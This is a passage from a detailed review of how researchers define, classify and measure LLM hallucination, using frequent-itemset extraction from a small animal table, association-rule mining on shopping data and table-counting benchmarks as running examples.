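*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed mostly at Meta, keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination but redefines them. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or isn't supported by it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it. The paper uses "factuality" for whether a statement is true of the world, and treats it as separate from hallucination.

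One of their examples works the same way as {hot}. A user supplies a document saying that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues class this as an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris. In their reverse case, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 this was out of date, but they don't call it a hallucination because it matched the model's training data.

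Bang and colleagues criticize the survey by Huang and colleagues, saying that it mixes hallucination with factuality and leaves out consistency with the training data. They have a practical reason for separating hallucination from factuality. Giving a model more knowledge, for example by having it search a collection of documents, can make it more factual, while teaching it to decline when it is unsure can reduce hallucination without adding any knowledge. Extra knowledge is useless for the animal table because the prompt already contains everything relevant, and it might do harm with the wrong-value table. Bang and colleagues warn that a model may hallucinate if it sticks to a well-known fact that the input contradicts, which is how {hot} could get into an answer.

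Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopted these definitions in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* to test 46 measures of a model's uncertainty. For intrinsic hallucinations, they used existing annotations of summaries, answers based on passages, and texts written from structured data. In these annotations, a true statement still counts as hallucinated if the supplied context doesn't support it. The measures that worked best on one task were often not the best on another. A method tested only on invented facts may therefore work poorly on misread tables, and calling both errors "fabrication" would hide this difference.

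HalluLens puts {feathers}, {2 legs, carnivore} and {4 legs, omnivore} into one category. That category shows whether to check the itemsets against the input or the world, but not how the model misused the input.

### Have newer surveys changed the definitions?

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, keep the division into factuality and faithfulness. They still define factual fabrication, the category that matters here, as output that looks factual but can't be verified against known real-world evidence. Alansari and Luqman also keep all five types.

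Yang and colleagues rename the faithfulness types. "Input confliction" is a conflict with the user's instruction or query, "preceding generation inconsistency" is a conflict with what the model wrote earlier, and "context fabrication" is content that goes beyond the material in the prompt or in retrieved documents. "Context fabrication" is probably the nearest published term to what Chadimová and colleagues meant, since it keeps the idea of making something up but applies to content missing from the supplied material. It suits {feathers}, and {hot} in the wrong-value table. It suits {4 legs, omnivore} much less well, because that pair is in the material and the model has only exaggerated its frequency.

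Yang and colleagues also offer a general formula. An output y is a hallucination if

p_v(y | x_input, x_external, f) < ε

where f is the model, v is a check of the output against the input, external knowledge or both, and ε is a cut-off. For itemsets the check can be a short program that returns 1 if σ(X) ≥ θ and 0 if not, so any cut-off between 0 and 1 gives the same verdict. But {hot} passes a check against external knowledge and fails one against the input, and the formula doesn't settle which should win. Liu and colleagues require evaluators to state this in advance as a conflict policy, and the itemset task shows why they need to.

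Alansari and Luqman's survey of hallucination illustrates instruction inconsistency with a user who asks for a one-sentence summary and gets a whole paragraph. This is closer to a missed support threshold than the untranslated question about France is, because the model attempts the right task but breaks a numerical limit. Their example of context inconsistency works less well. The passage says that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*, and the model says that it was painted in the 17th century. The example is supposed to be about the supplied text, but the passage gives no date, so a reader needs to know when Leonardo lived to see the mistake.

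### Eleven narrower categories

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, a paper on training models to detect hallucinations, expand the five types into 11 categories. They also give written criteria for telling similar categories apart, which makes their scheme easier to test on itemsets than the others. Four of the categories are relevant to wrong or incomplete lists:

- **Contradiction with Input Content** means that the output conflicts with the input. A reader must be able to refute it from the input alone, without outside knowledge.
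- **Baseless Information** means that the output adds something unsupported when the task requires strict adherence to the input. The addition must not conflict with the input.
- **Task Requirement Inconsistency** means that the output misses a stated requirement, such as format, length, subject or tone. It must have no other fault.
- **Information Omission** means that the output leaves out details that the task required.

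Xu and colleagues illustrate two of these with one task. The user asks the model to correct the spelling and grammar of "The dog barked loudley at it's foe." If the model corrects the sentence but adds that the foe was a squirrel on a branch, the added detail is Baseless Information. If it returns only "The dog barked loudly", leaving out the foe is Information Omission.

{2 legs, carnivore} and {4 legs, omnivore} are both Contradictions with Input Content, since counting rows refutes them. Xu and colleagues match this category to context inconsistency in the older taxonomy. {feathers} is harder to place, but by the written criteria it is also a Contradiction, because the table shows whether two of its rows contain "feathers". Someone who applied the categories by feel would probably call it Baseless Information, because the model has added a word that wasn't in the input, as in the squirrel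 example. The squirrel differs because the original sentence doesn't say what the dog was barking at.

Under HAD's criteria, a false itemset can't be a fabrication, even if it contains a word that the model made up. HAD has two categories of fabrication, Fabricated Entity and Fictional Attribution (an invented claim about something real). Both require a task that depends on real-world accuracy and an output that is consistent with the input, and a false itemset fails both conditions.

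HAD still assumes that the input and the world agree. An output with a Task Requirement Inconsistency must otherwise match both the input and general world knowledge. Suppose a user asks for triples from the wrong-value table and the model returns the pair {6 legs, cold}. The pair is frequent in the table, and its only fault as an answer is that it has two items instead of three. But it is false of the four mammals, so it doesn't strictly qualify as a Task Requirement Inconsistency, even though that category fits it best.

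The 11 categories are most useful for classifying omissions. Huang and colleagues don't mention incomplete output in any of their five types. Xu and colleagues have a category for it, which they trace to "undertranslation", a term for translations that leave something out. Chadimová and colleagues report omissions separately, as low recall, and say that an answer with missing itemsets but no false ones contains no hallucinations. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' definition, because leaving out {omnivore, no eggs} doesn't make an answer false unless the answer includes a claim that its list is complete. But omission can be the larger problem, as it was for Gemini 2 Flash Thinking.

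### The labels side by side

In the table below, "stated" means a paper applies the label to this kind of error or names the error in its definition. "Inferred" means the label follows from applying the paper's definition to itemsets. The "five types" are those of Huang and colleagues.

| Error | Original itemset paper | Five types | HalluLens | HAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent item | Factual fabrication (stated) | Context inconsistency (inferred) | Intrinsic (inferred) | Contradiction with Input Content, or loosely Baseless Information (inferred) |
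| Unobserved combination | Factual fabrication (stated) | Context inconsistency (inferred) | Intrinsic (inferred) | Contradiction with Input Content (inferred) |
| Below-threshold itemset | Factual fabrication (stated), and instruction inconsistency if the model disregarded the threshold (inferred) | Context inconsistency, and instruction inconsistency if the model disregarded the threshold (inferred) | Intrinsic (inferred) | Contradiction with Input Content, or Task Requirement Inconsistency if the model counted correctly (inferred) |
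| Wrong length or format | Instruction inconsistency (inferred) | Instruction inconsistency (inferred) | No clear place (inferred) | Task Requirement Inconsistency (stated for format, inferred for itemset length) |
| Omission | Not a hallucination (stated) | Instruction inconsistency at most, because the prompt says "all" (inferred) | No clear place (inferred) | Information Omission (stated) |

Most of the cells are inferences because only the original paper discusses itemsets. It is also the only one of the four whose labels classify unobserved combinations and below-threshold itemsets as fabrication.

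Its reference to instruction inconsistency is easier to defend. The researchers apply the term when a model "disregards explicit task constraints", but they don't say which constraints they mean. The threshold is the most likely one, though the required length and format would also qualify. There is a separate dispute over whether ignoring such constraints should count as hallucination at all.

### How well can people separate the categories?

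A detailed scheme is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on this from their test set, which they built by having GPT-4o insert one error of a specified type into each correct output. Two annotators, both from the paper's team, then independently judged whether each of 1,240 examples fitted the definition of its type and met all the additional criteria. They agreed on 80.56% of the examples, and 66.37% passed.

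The annotators reached what sounds like fairly good agreement on an easy version of the task. They already knew which type the error was supposed to be and only had to accept or reject it. Someone sorting false itemsets would have to choose from all 11 categories, and the figure doesn't measure how often two people would make the same choice. The annotators were also experts who knew the scheme well.

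Chance accounts for part of the agreement too. If an example passed when both annotators accepted it, each must have accepted about three quarters of the examples. Two people who accepted that many at random would agree more than 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be a little under 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that moderate agreement.

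Some of the rejected examples may have had faults unrelated to the categories, such as a second error or a wrongly marked passage, so the disagreement may not be only about definitions. Still, some categories seem harder to recognize than others. The detector that Xu and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 85% for Baseless Information, 71% for Contradiction with Input Content and 47% for Task Requirement Inconsistency.

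A program can do most of the sorting of unsupported itemsets, so two people could disagree about what to call the groups but not about which itemsets belong together, except that the program can't tell a miscount from a failure to apply the threshold.

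## Does ignoring a stated condition count as hallucination?

If a model lists {4 legs, omnivore} because it miscounted the rows, the error is a hallucination in the broad sense. Researchers disagree about whether the model is also hallucinating if it correctly counts one row but lists the pair anyway, ignoring the user's threshold of 2.

### Intent hallucination

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) makes the fullest case for calling an ignored condition a hallucination. It uses the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that fails to address part of the query, whether or not the answer is factually accurate. This includes omission, where the model leaves out a condition, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the query doesn't contain, for example by summarizing an article the user forgot to paste in.

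The paper's main example of omission is a request for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o's list began with Ferdinand Magellan, described as originally from Portugal but sailing under the Spanish flag, even though his Portuguese origin ruled him out.

The formal definition compares two sets of conditions. Let q be the query, C(q) the set of conditions it contains, and P_θ the model's probability distribution over answers. Ideally, the answer depends only on those conditions:

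P_θ(· | q) = P_θ(· | C(q))

The researchers argue that, in practice, a model may act on a different set of conditions, Ĉ(q), with one missing or replaced. Intent hallucination is the deviation of the resulting answer from the ideal one.

Suppose a user asks for all pairs in the animal table with a support of at least 2. If Ĉ(q) lacks the threshold, the model might list all 58 pairs that occur in the table, including 44 below the threshold. If Ĉ(q) contains "exactly 2", the model would return five correct pairs and omit the other nine. Llama 3.1 405B returned 30 false itemsets in its 25 answers about the true table. A single list of all 58 pairs would have contained 44, so the model can't have given one.

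Under this definition, a miscount is not an intent hallucination, because a model that applies every condition but counts the fox's row twice is still acting on C(q).

Other researchers define hallucination more broadly. *HalluScan*, a 2026 benchmark, lists "instruction hallucination" alongside factual and faithfulness hallucination, and defines it as failure to respect explicit constraints in the prompt. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts an answer as a faithfulness hallucination if it leaves any requirement unmet, even if everything in the answer is true. By that standard, omitting {omnivore, no eggs} from a list of "all" frequent pairs would also be a hallucination.

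### Scoring an itemset request

Hao and colleagues measure intent hallucination with a metric they call Constraint Score. A language model, GPT-4o by default, splits the query into short conditions and sorts them into three groups. Mandatory conditions concern the location, time, subject or action and have a weight of 3. Important conditions concern qualifiers or quantities and have a weight of 2. Anything else is optional, with a weight of 1. GPT-4o then decides whether the answer meets each condition. With α_g as the weight of group g, C_g(q) as the conditions in that group, and S(c, y) as 1 if answer y meets condition c and 0 if not:

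W_t = Σ_g α_g |C_g(q)|

W_s = Σ_g α_g Σ_{c ∈ C_g(q)} S(c, y)

Constraint Score = 10 × W_s / W_t

Take the request "List the itemsets of length 2 that occur in at least two rows of this table, written as Python sets." One reasonable way to split it is:

| Condition | Group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is about itemsets in this table | Mandatory (subject) | 3 |
| The answer lists them | Mandatory (action) | 3 |
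| Each has a support of at least 2 | Important (quantity) | 2 |
| Each has a length of 2 | Important (quantity) | 2 |
| Each is a Python set | Optional (other) | 1 |

The total weight is 11. An answer that includes {4 legs, omnivore} fails the support condition and scores 10 × 9/11, or 8.2. An answer that breaks only the format condition scores 9.1, and one that breaks both support and length scores 6.4. Hao and colleagues interpret 9 or more as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial adherence, and 7 or less as major intent hallucination, so 8.2 falls between partial and strong adherence.

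The score is a poor fit for lists because it gives no partial credit within a condition. A model that returned the 14 frequent pairs plus {4 legs, omnivore} would have 93% precision, and one that returned all 91 possible pairs would have 15%, but both would score 8.2. The score also depends on how GPT-4o groups the conditions. If it treated "frequent itemsets" as the subject of the request, the threshold would be mandatory, and either answer would score 7.5.

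The score also doesn't reflect the distinction in the researchers' own definition. A miscount and a disregarded threshold each lower the score by two points out of 11, but only the disregarded threshold is an intent hallucination.

Hao and colleagues tested the metric against human grades for 1,000 answers. The mean squared error was 0.50, compared with 4.72 when GPT-4o gave each answer an overall mark. But the human graders also had instructions to calculate a Constraint Score condition by condition, so the close match shows that GPT-4o applies the scheme much as people do. It is little evidence that the scheme captures what users care about.

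A model that grades a list of itemsets would also have to count the rows, which is the step that may have gone wrong in the original answer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a model acting as judge rated 66% of answers fully compliant when the prompt had ten instructions, while a program put the share at 21%. There is no reason to check itemsets with anything but a program.

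### What the FAITHQA benchmark found

Hao and colleagues built FAITHQA, a benchmark of 20,068 problems. 5,000 problems test for omission by asking for lists, stories or poems. The other 15,068 test for misinterpretation by leaving out a text the model needs. To save money, they ran seven models from 2023 and 2024 on random samples of 150 questions.

On the list questions, which are the closest to itemset extraction, these shares of answers met every condition:

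| Model | Answers meeting every condition |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% |

The models did much worse when a text was missing. None reached 30% on any of the three tasks of this kind, and GPT-4o scored between 6% and 12%.

The paper's figures don't support its claim that the share of perfect answers "consistently declines" as conditions are added. The researchers compared easy questions (up to four conditions) with hard ones (more than four) for seven models on three topics. The share fell in 16 of these 21 comparisons and rose in five. For Llama 3 70B, the best model on these questions, it rose from 48% to 66% on culture and from 52% to 63% on history. The researchers also deliberately wrote the simpler questions about well-known subjects and the more complex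 ones about obscure subjects, so a drop could reflect missing knowledge as much as the number of conditions.

The other problem is that the researchers' conclusion about fact-checking conflicts with their own definition. A column labelled "Fact" gives the percentage of faulty answers that are factually accurate. By that definition, a lower value means fact-checking would catch more of the faulty answers. Larger models have lower values than smaller ones from the same family, but the researchers conclude that fact-checking catches fewer of the larger models' errors. On easy culture questions, 55% of GPT-4o's faulty answers were factually accurate, compared with 82% for GPT-4o mini. A fact-checker would therefore have found something wrong in 45% of GPT-4o's faulty answers but only 18% of GPT-4o mini's.

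Still, the column supports the basic idea behind intent hallucination. In most comparisons, more than half of the faulty answers contained no factual error, so a checker who looked only for false statements would have passed them.

### Several conditions at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 conditions, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or keeping within a word count, and checked every answer with a program. With eight conditions, models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven conditions, while Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the original itemset experiment, did so at two. The itemset prompt sets at least three conditions, on support, length and format.

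Vasileva attributes the collapse to each extra condition adding another chance to fail, because failures to meet different conditions were nearly independent of each other. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations of four to ten user turns. Across 14 models, the average share of answers that met every condition was 33.4% with one condition, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the share of individual conditions met stayed between 33% and 40%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every condition in 48.4% of tasks. These percentages don't carry over to everyday requests because the conditions are unusually awkward, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position. Models did just as well on conditions from the opening turn as on recent ones, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem.

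Some recent models follow many conditions well if each applies to only one part of the answer. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on drafting documents, with conditions attached either to particular sections or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 with section-level conditions, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88. With conditions on the whole text, their averages fell to 0.71 and 0.65, even though there were far fewer conditions, and no model scored above 0.85. A support threshold resembles a condition on the whole text, since every itemset in the answer has to meet it. But LIFT tests prose writing, so the comparison with itemsets is only an analogy.

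### Reserving the word for false beliefs

Liu and colleagues want a narrower meaning. In their unified definition, hallucination is an inaccurate picture of the world that shows in the output, so not every wrong answer qualifies. They worry that a broad term makes results hard to interpret. For example, if a developer reports 40% fewer hallucinations under a broad definition, readers can't tell what improved.

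The three things an evaluator has to specify are already settled for the animal table: the reference world is the four rows, the model sees all of them, and they override general knowledge. A truth function T then labels each claim c that the model makes in response to input x as true, false or unknown. If K(y) is the set of claims in answer y, the answer contains a hallucination when:

∃ c ∈ K(y) such that T(x, c) = false

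In the animal table, the statement "at least two rows contain 4 legs and omnivore" is false, and "the fox has four legs and is an omnivore" is true. "Badgers are omnivores" is unknown, because no row describes a badger.

Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucination from two other errors that AI agents make. In both, the agent's beliefs are correct, but in a planning error it chooses the wrong action, and in an instruction-following error it ignores the goal. If a user asks for triples and the model returns the pair {4 legs, warm blood}, this is an instruction-following error, because everything the output states about the rows is true. Writing the pair in round brackets is also an instruction-following error, because the choice of brackets doesn't change what the output states about the animals.

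The threshold is harder to classify because it is a condition about the data. If listing {4 legs, omnivore} amounts to claiming that at least two rows contain it, the answer includes a false claim even if the model counted correctly. The formal definition then counts this as a hallucination, while the separate category for correct beliefs counts it as an instruction-following error. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as a matter of incorrect beliefs, but they also allow that a model with an excellent internal picture of a chess game could hallucinate by making overconfident statements.

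The conflict disappears if the model writes the count beside the pair. "{4 legs, omnivore}: 1 row" makes no false claim about the table, just as GPT-4o's answer about Magellan's origins was true, but the entry doesn't belong on the list. Without the count, a user would reasonably assume the pair is frequent and be misled about the table, whatever the model had counted. That user could fairly call the output a hallucination, even if the term misidentifies what went wrong in the model.

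Research on instruction following gives some support to the narrower meaning by measuring missed conditions separately. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, separately checks the state the agent leaves behind, its final response and its compliance with instructions. In tasks with added instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts failed only the instruction check. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, has a category called "instruction unfollowing", which covers ignored instructions, missing sections and formatting violations. Xu and colleagues do count a missed task requirement as hallucination in their HAD taxonomy, but they attribute it to a failure to follow instructions, not to contradictions in content.

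But failures on instruction-following tests can also be miscounts. A model that writes 48 words when asked for 50 fails the condition but has hardly ignored it. Vasileva also scored answers with partial credit for such near misses. Llama 3.1 405B met 46% of conditions outright but earned 75% with partial credit, so many of its failures were attempts that fell short. A false itemset could arise the same way, if the model tries to apply the threshold but miscounts.

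### Asking the model for its counts

Researchers care about what lies behind an error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, and 19 ranked whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it as the most important dimension. For itemsets, the corresponding question is whether the model has the wrong count or fails to use the right one. The obvious way to find out is to ask for the support of every itemset it returned:

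| Itemset returned | True support | Count the model gives | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4 legs, omnivore} | 1 | 2 | It miscounted and has a false belief about the table |
| {4 legs, omnivore} | 1 | 1 | It disregarded the threshold |
| {2 legs, carnivore} | 0 | 1 | It miscounted, and also disregarded the threshold |

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used a similar method with facts about scientists. They gave a description that fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Separate questions tested the model on the relevant facts. Across eight model configurations, the error rate when choosing between the two names ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and the model made many of these errors despite answering the separate questions correctly. Hu and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, although the model had the knowledge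 it needed. Liu and colleagues might agree, since naming the wrong scientist is a false claim.

The weakness of the method is that a count given afterwards may not reflect how the model produced the list. A model can write {4 legs, omnivore} because the items look plausible together, and count the rows for the first time when the user asks. If that count is correct, the model would seem to have ignored the threshold, even though it had not counted the pair when it wrote the list.

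Whether the test is run in the same chat or a new one can also bias the result. In the same chat, the model's list is still in context, and the model may give a count of 2 because that fits the list, so disregard would look like miscounting. In a new chat, the model has to count only one pair, which is easier than searching the whole table. It may then count correctly even if it miscounted before, and the original error would be mistaken for disregard. Running the test both ways would at least show whether the choice of chat changes the diagnosis.

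Research is mixed on how far to trust models' accounts of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, warns that such accounts can be coherent but misleading, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision being explained. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to avoid certain ingredients in recipes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing its constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. This shows that behaviour and self-report can move in opposite directions, although that model learned its constraints in training, whereas an itemset prompt states the threshold explicitly. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations helped other models predict their behaviour, correcting about a third of the wrong predictions in the best cases. A reported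 count is therefore some evidence about the cause of an error, but not conclusive evidence.

Changing the threshold would provide evidence that doesn't depend on self-report. Raising it from 2 to 3 reduces the number of frequent pairs in the animal table from 14 to 9. If a model lists {4 legs, omnivore} because it has counted two rows, the pair should disappear along with the five correct pairs that have a support of 2. If the model is ignoring the threshold, all six should stay. Answers vary between runs, so a researcher would have to repeat both prompts many times before giving much weight to a single pair.

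## Do newer models still report patterns that the data do not support?

Newer models have superseded all those that Chadimová and colleagues tested on the animal table. In the closest recent experiment, reported in *DiSARM*, Liu and Kashima (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 look for association rules in shopping data. Many of its rules failed a statistical test, but a rule can fail that test without being made up.

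### Ten rules from a table of shopping baskets

Liu and Kashima used three public datasets: Instacart (3,346,083 transactions), Retail (7,501) and Groceries (9,835). A transaction is one customer's basket of products. They randomly assigned 70% of the baskets to mining, 10% to validation and 20% to a final test, and did this five times with different random splits.

GPT-5.1 received a random subset of the baskets as an HTML table, with one basket per row. The prompt required it to inspect the table directly and write exactly ten rules of the form "IF [product A] THEN [product B]", each with a one-sentence reason. A second version of the prompt required unexpected rules, linking products that occur together without an obvious connection, and the link had to be "statistically significant given the subset of market baskets".

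For comparison, the researchers ran FP-Growth, an exact algorithm that finds the same frequent itemsets as Apriori, but faster. Three classical methods then ranked the resulting rules by different measures of strength and kept the top ten. DiSARM, the researchers' own method, also starts from exactly counted rules. It discards those that fail on the validation baskets, has GPT-5.1 rate how surprising the rest are, and picks ten that are both surprising and varied.

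### The test on unseen baskets

A rule passed the final test if it met two conditions in the held-back baskets. The first is a lift above 1, where

lift(A → B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A lift of 1 means that customers who buy A are no more likely than anyone else to buy B, and a lift of 2 means that they are twice as likely.

The second condition is statistical significance. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing at least the observed number of joint purchases if A and B were unrelated. Testing ten rules makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance, so Liu and Kashima applied the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment. The adjustment sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and passes that rule and every rule with a smaller p-value.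 A rule with a p-value of 0.03 passes if the other nine have much lower p-values, but fails if they all have high ones.

This test measures something different from support. In the animal table, {4 legs, no eggs} occurs in two rows, so it is frequent at a threshold of 2. But three of the four animals have four legs and three lay no eggs, so the expected count by chance is 2.25 rows. The lift is therefore 0.89, and a rule linking the two would fail the test. {2 legs, omnivore} occurs in only one row and isn't frequent, yet its lift is 2. Neither rule could be significant, because the lowest possible p-value with four rows is 1/6. All 47 frequent itemsets in that table are correct, but every rule derived from them would fail the test.

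### How many rules passed

Each percentage below covers 50 rules, ten from each of the five splits:

| Source of the rules | Instacart | Retail | Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ordinary rules | 98% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1, surprising rules | 44% | 10% | 2% |
| Classical, ranked by lift | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| Classical, ranked by Piatetsky-Shapiro measure | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Classical, ranked by J-measure | 100% | 98% | 100% |
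| DiSARM | 100% | 74% | 84% |

(The Piatetsky-Shapiro measure is the observed share of joint purchases minus the share that chance predicts. The J-measure is the amount of information that buying A gives about buying B.)

When the prompt asked for ordinary rules, GPT-5.1 nearly matched the classical methods on Instacart. That test used about 669,000 baskets, enough to confirm even weak associations. The tests on Retail and Groceries used only about 1,500 and 2,000 baskets, and more rules failed.

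Exact counting didn't prevent failures either. An algorithm had counted all of DiSARM's rules, and DiSARM had screened them on separate baskets, but on Groceries they passed only as often as GPT-5.1's ordinary rules. The classical methods did better partly because they kept the strongest associations, while DiSARM looked for surprising ones.

The paper reports a minimum confidence of 0.3 for the miner, but DiSARM's rules for Instacart had an average confidence of 0.26 in the test baskets. Chance can't explain the gap, because the mining and test baskets are both very large sets drawn at random from the same dataset. The miner's real settings may therefore have differed from the stated ones.

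### Were the surprising rules made up?

Only one of GPT-5.1's 50 surprising rules for Groceries passed. The 50 rules had a mean support of 0.001 in the test baskets, or about two baskets out of 1,967. The classical miner's support threshold was 0.01, or about 20 baskets. The surprising rules' mean support was also below the miner's threshold on Retail (0.002 against 0.01) and Instacart (under 0.0005 against 0.001).

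A pair of products that occurs in two of the 1,967 baskets must have a lift of at least about 5.6 to reach a p-value of 0.05, and the adjustment can raise this minimum. The surprising Groceries rules had a mean lift of 1.12, so on average their products occurred together about as often as unrelated products would. GPT-5.1's ordinary rules for the same dataset had a mean support of 0.033, so most of them probably contained products that customers do buy together.

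The surprising rules were therefore mostly unsupported as general claims about shoppers. But GPT-5.1 may have read its table correctly, because a pair can occur in the sample and be rare elsewhere. In a sample of 200 baskets, for example, a single joint purchase would give a pair a support of 0.005, five times the average in the test baskets. The paper doesn't give the sample's size or the number of times each pair occurred in it. The counts would show whether GPT-5.1 made up a pair or found a real one that was too rare to support a general rule.

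These rules also aren't below-threshold itemsets like those in the animal experiment, because neither prompt mentioned a support threshold. GPT-5.1 may not have followed the request for statistical significance, but Fisher's test would have been difficult to run just by reading a table.

The quota also matters, because a model that must write exactly ten surprising rules can't stop at three if the table contains only three. There may not have been ten good ones to find. Liu and Kashima had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the surprise of each rule from 1 to 5. On Groceries, GPT-5.1's surprising rules averaged 4.04, while those DiSARM selected from the validated candidates averaged 1.64. DiSARM also selected for variety, which lowers the score somewhat, but the gap suggests that few rules were both very surprising and well supported.

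GPT-5.1 fell from 84% to 2% on the same dataset when the request changed. The 2% result is good evidence that asking for surprising patterns produces unreliable ones, but it is a poor measure of how often the model misreads a table.

### Counting and filtering without code

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) measures table reading more directly. It tested ten model configurations on 24 synthetic spreadsheets modelled on private equity portfolios. Each prompt contained a whole spreadsheet as comma-separated text and one question, such as how many companies each fund holds or which funds have unsold investments. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% correctly. GPT-5.2 with reasoning reached 80.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning 80.2%.

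Accuracy averaged 86.2% on the easiest spreadsheet and 48.6% on the largest, which lists 152 companies in eight funds. Those averages include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so they understate the stronger models' accuracy. The drop may reflect the complicated layout as well as the number of rows.

The scoring could count a list as correct even if it contained a false itemset. Ravnik and colleagues compared lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of different entries in both together. Their second scoring stage accepted a similarity of 0.75 or higher. A list of the 14 frequent animal pairs plus the false itemset {4 legs, omnivore} has a similarity of 14/15, or 0.93, so it would pass.

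Simpler records show the effect of length more clearly. In *User as Code* (2026), a language model answered questions about trips, meals, transactions and other records in its prompt. Every answer was correct with up to 100 records, but accuracy fell to 90% with 200 and with 500 because the model miscounted. The test had 100 cases across five sizes. If the cases were split evenly, 90% means two wrong answers out of 20, so it is uncertain exactly where errors begin.

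Models do worse on longer inputs. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify many short texts and report totals, such as the number of texts in each category. At 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%, even though answers that were off by one earned three-quarters credit. The models could label single texts well, so the researchers attributed the difficulty to finding and combining the relevant items. Low scores don't always reflect wrong counts, since 56.3% of a sample of 2,400 DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces never reached an answer.

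A model can also miscount when it has only the rows it needs. *TableRouter* (2026) describes a test of 45 questions (41 counts and four sums) in which the prompt contained every relevant row in under 2,000 tokens. When the researchers added precomputed statistics, including the count and the sum, to the same rows, two small models improved. Qwen2.5-7B answered 18 more questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 15 more. Qwen3.5-9B, which is newer and only slightly larger, did much better from the rows alone and gained only three correct answers, which could be chance.

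*Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026) recommends showing a model one row at a time by default when it has to select rows that meet a condition on their meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better this way. GPT-5 was an exception, doing as well or better with all the rows in one prompt, which was also cheaper. An itemset's support depends on several rows, so the results of checking each row separately would still have to be added up.

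### What changes when the model can run code

A program can do the counting. In *User as Code*, giving the model a Python tool restored perfect accuracy at every size up to 500 records. The model still had to write the correct program, but counting tidy records takes about one line of code.

Code helps less when the model has to decide what to look for. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted known patterns in public tables of 1,000 rows, then asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find them using Python. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data quality, such as which column marks corrupted rows, but only 41.9% of questions about how the columns affect an outcome. One question of the second kind asked which column has its best effect at a middle value, and what that value is.

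A model that names the wrong column there has reported a pattern that the table doesn't support, even if its code ran without error. The question, like the quota of ten rules, implies that there is something to find. When Jia and colleagues supplied precomputed summaries and fitted effects, accuracy on these questions rose to 68.0%, so much of the difficulty lay in searching through possible columns and analyses.

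Liu and Kashima cite three studies of models that explore data, and these also show that running code does not prevent every error. Their HTML-table prompt comes from the first, *An LLM-Based Approach for Insight Generation in Data Analysis*, by Sánchez Pérez, Boukhary and colleagues (2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write short "insights" about six databases in several ways and checked 321 claims by hand. Insights from the HTML table and from ChatGPT's data analysis feature, which writes and runs Python, were among the least correct. The researchers' own method did better by breaking broad questions into small ones and answering each with a database query. In 58 of its answers and summaries, they found no misreported query results. Its errors came mostly from misinterpreting the question.

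Some insights in that study scored low for reasons other than fabrication. An insight that recommended an action, such as targeting users who often switch roles, scored zero because the database could neither confirm nor refute it.

The second study is closer in form to itemset extraction because the answer is a set of pairs. In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain in which some producers shipped poor goods. AI agents had to use order and sales records to identify which supplier-product pairs were to blame. Across 300 runs, the agents' answers had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.36 to the correct set. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.87 at its highest reasoning setting but 0.37 at a low one.

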